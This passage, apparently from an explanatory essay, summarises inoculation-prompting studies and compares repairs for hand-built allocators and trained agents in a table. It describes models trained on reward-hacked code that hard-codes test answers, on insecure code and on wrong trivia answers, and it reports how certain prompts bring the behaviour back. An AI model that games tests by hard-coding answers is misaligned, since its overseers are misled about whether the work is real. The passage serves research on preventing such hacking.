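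In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming solutions that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. During training, they added an instruction requesting this, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". When tested without the instruction, the model hard-coded answers less often and solved more problems correctly than a model trained on the same solutions without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than before training. Irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on the language C#, were much less effective.

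Another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), suggests that a model has less to learn from behaviour that the prompt already led it to expect. This kind of training reduces $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the example answer. Suppose a hacked answer has a probability of 0.02 under an ordinary prompt and 0.6 under one that requests the hack. Then $-\log p$ is 3.9 for the ordinary prompt and 0.5 for the one that requests the hack, so training with the second prompt puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

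The instruction has to describe whatever the developer wants to suppress, so the developer must know about the hack beforehand. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the prompt, the models showed little broad misalignment but still wrote insecure code. Small changes in wording can also matter. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues changed "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" and the instruction became much less effective. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation also made the model more likely to misbehave on request.

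Wichers and colleagues trained models only on worked examples and left reinforcement learning to later work. Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation on two of their puzzle-solving models by adding to the training prompts a sentence saying the test would pass perfectly. Both models hacked nearly every puzzle during training, but almost none once the sentence was removed.

However, the behaviour can return. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When it was given that prompt again, about 12% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had generated the training examples itself, and about 22% if another model had. In an experiment with insecure code, harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also triggered misalignment. *Evaluation-Conditioned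 Training* (2026) proposes labelling how strict the evaluation is, so that the model learns how behaviour should change with better oversight, but tests the idea only in two small experiments.

Such permission is useless in a handwritten allocator, but it has a rough equivalent for an allocator with learned target values. Suppose the commander had orders to favour the hospital district for a few weeks. If the data record when those orders were in force, the program can learn to favour the district only during such periods. Without that record, it may learn to value the district more highly at all times.

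### The repairs compared

Some of these effects come from experiments and others are predictions based on how the systems work.

| Repair | Effect on an allocator | Effect on a trained agent | Reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing weights during use | The next plan follows the new weights, but overall mission performance did not improve significantly | None until retraining | Only the allocator recalculates its objective |
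| Hard constraints | Guaranteed within the planning model, but may leave no admissible plan | Reliable if the surrounding system enforces them, less so if the agent only learns them | A solver rejects forbidden plans, whereas training only discourages them |
| Strict priority | Removes needless detours, but may starve whatever ranks lower | Similar in principle, without proof that the agent found the best policy | Training is an imperfect search |
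| Correcting the objective, including ageing | Works at the next plan | Requires retraining, and old behaviour may return with certain cues | Training changes the network itself |
| Filtering and robust assignment | Reduce churning and losses from bad readings | Little help with a hackable test | The test is flawed, not noisy |
| Staying close to trusted behaviour | Avoids extreme plans, but preserves old neglect | Prevented reward hacking in five simulated environments, with uneven gains | Little difference, because both proxies fail in unusual cases |
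| Inoculation prompting | None | Can reduce hacking or its spread, but certain prompts may bring the behaviour back | Only the trained agent generalizes from its training |
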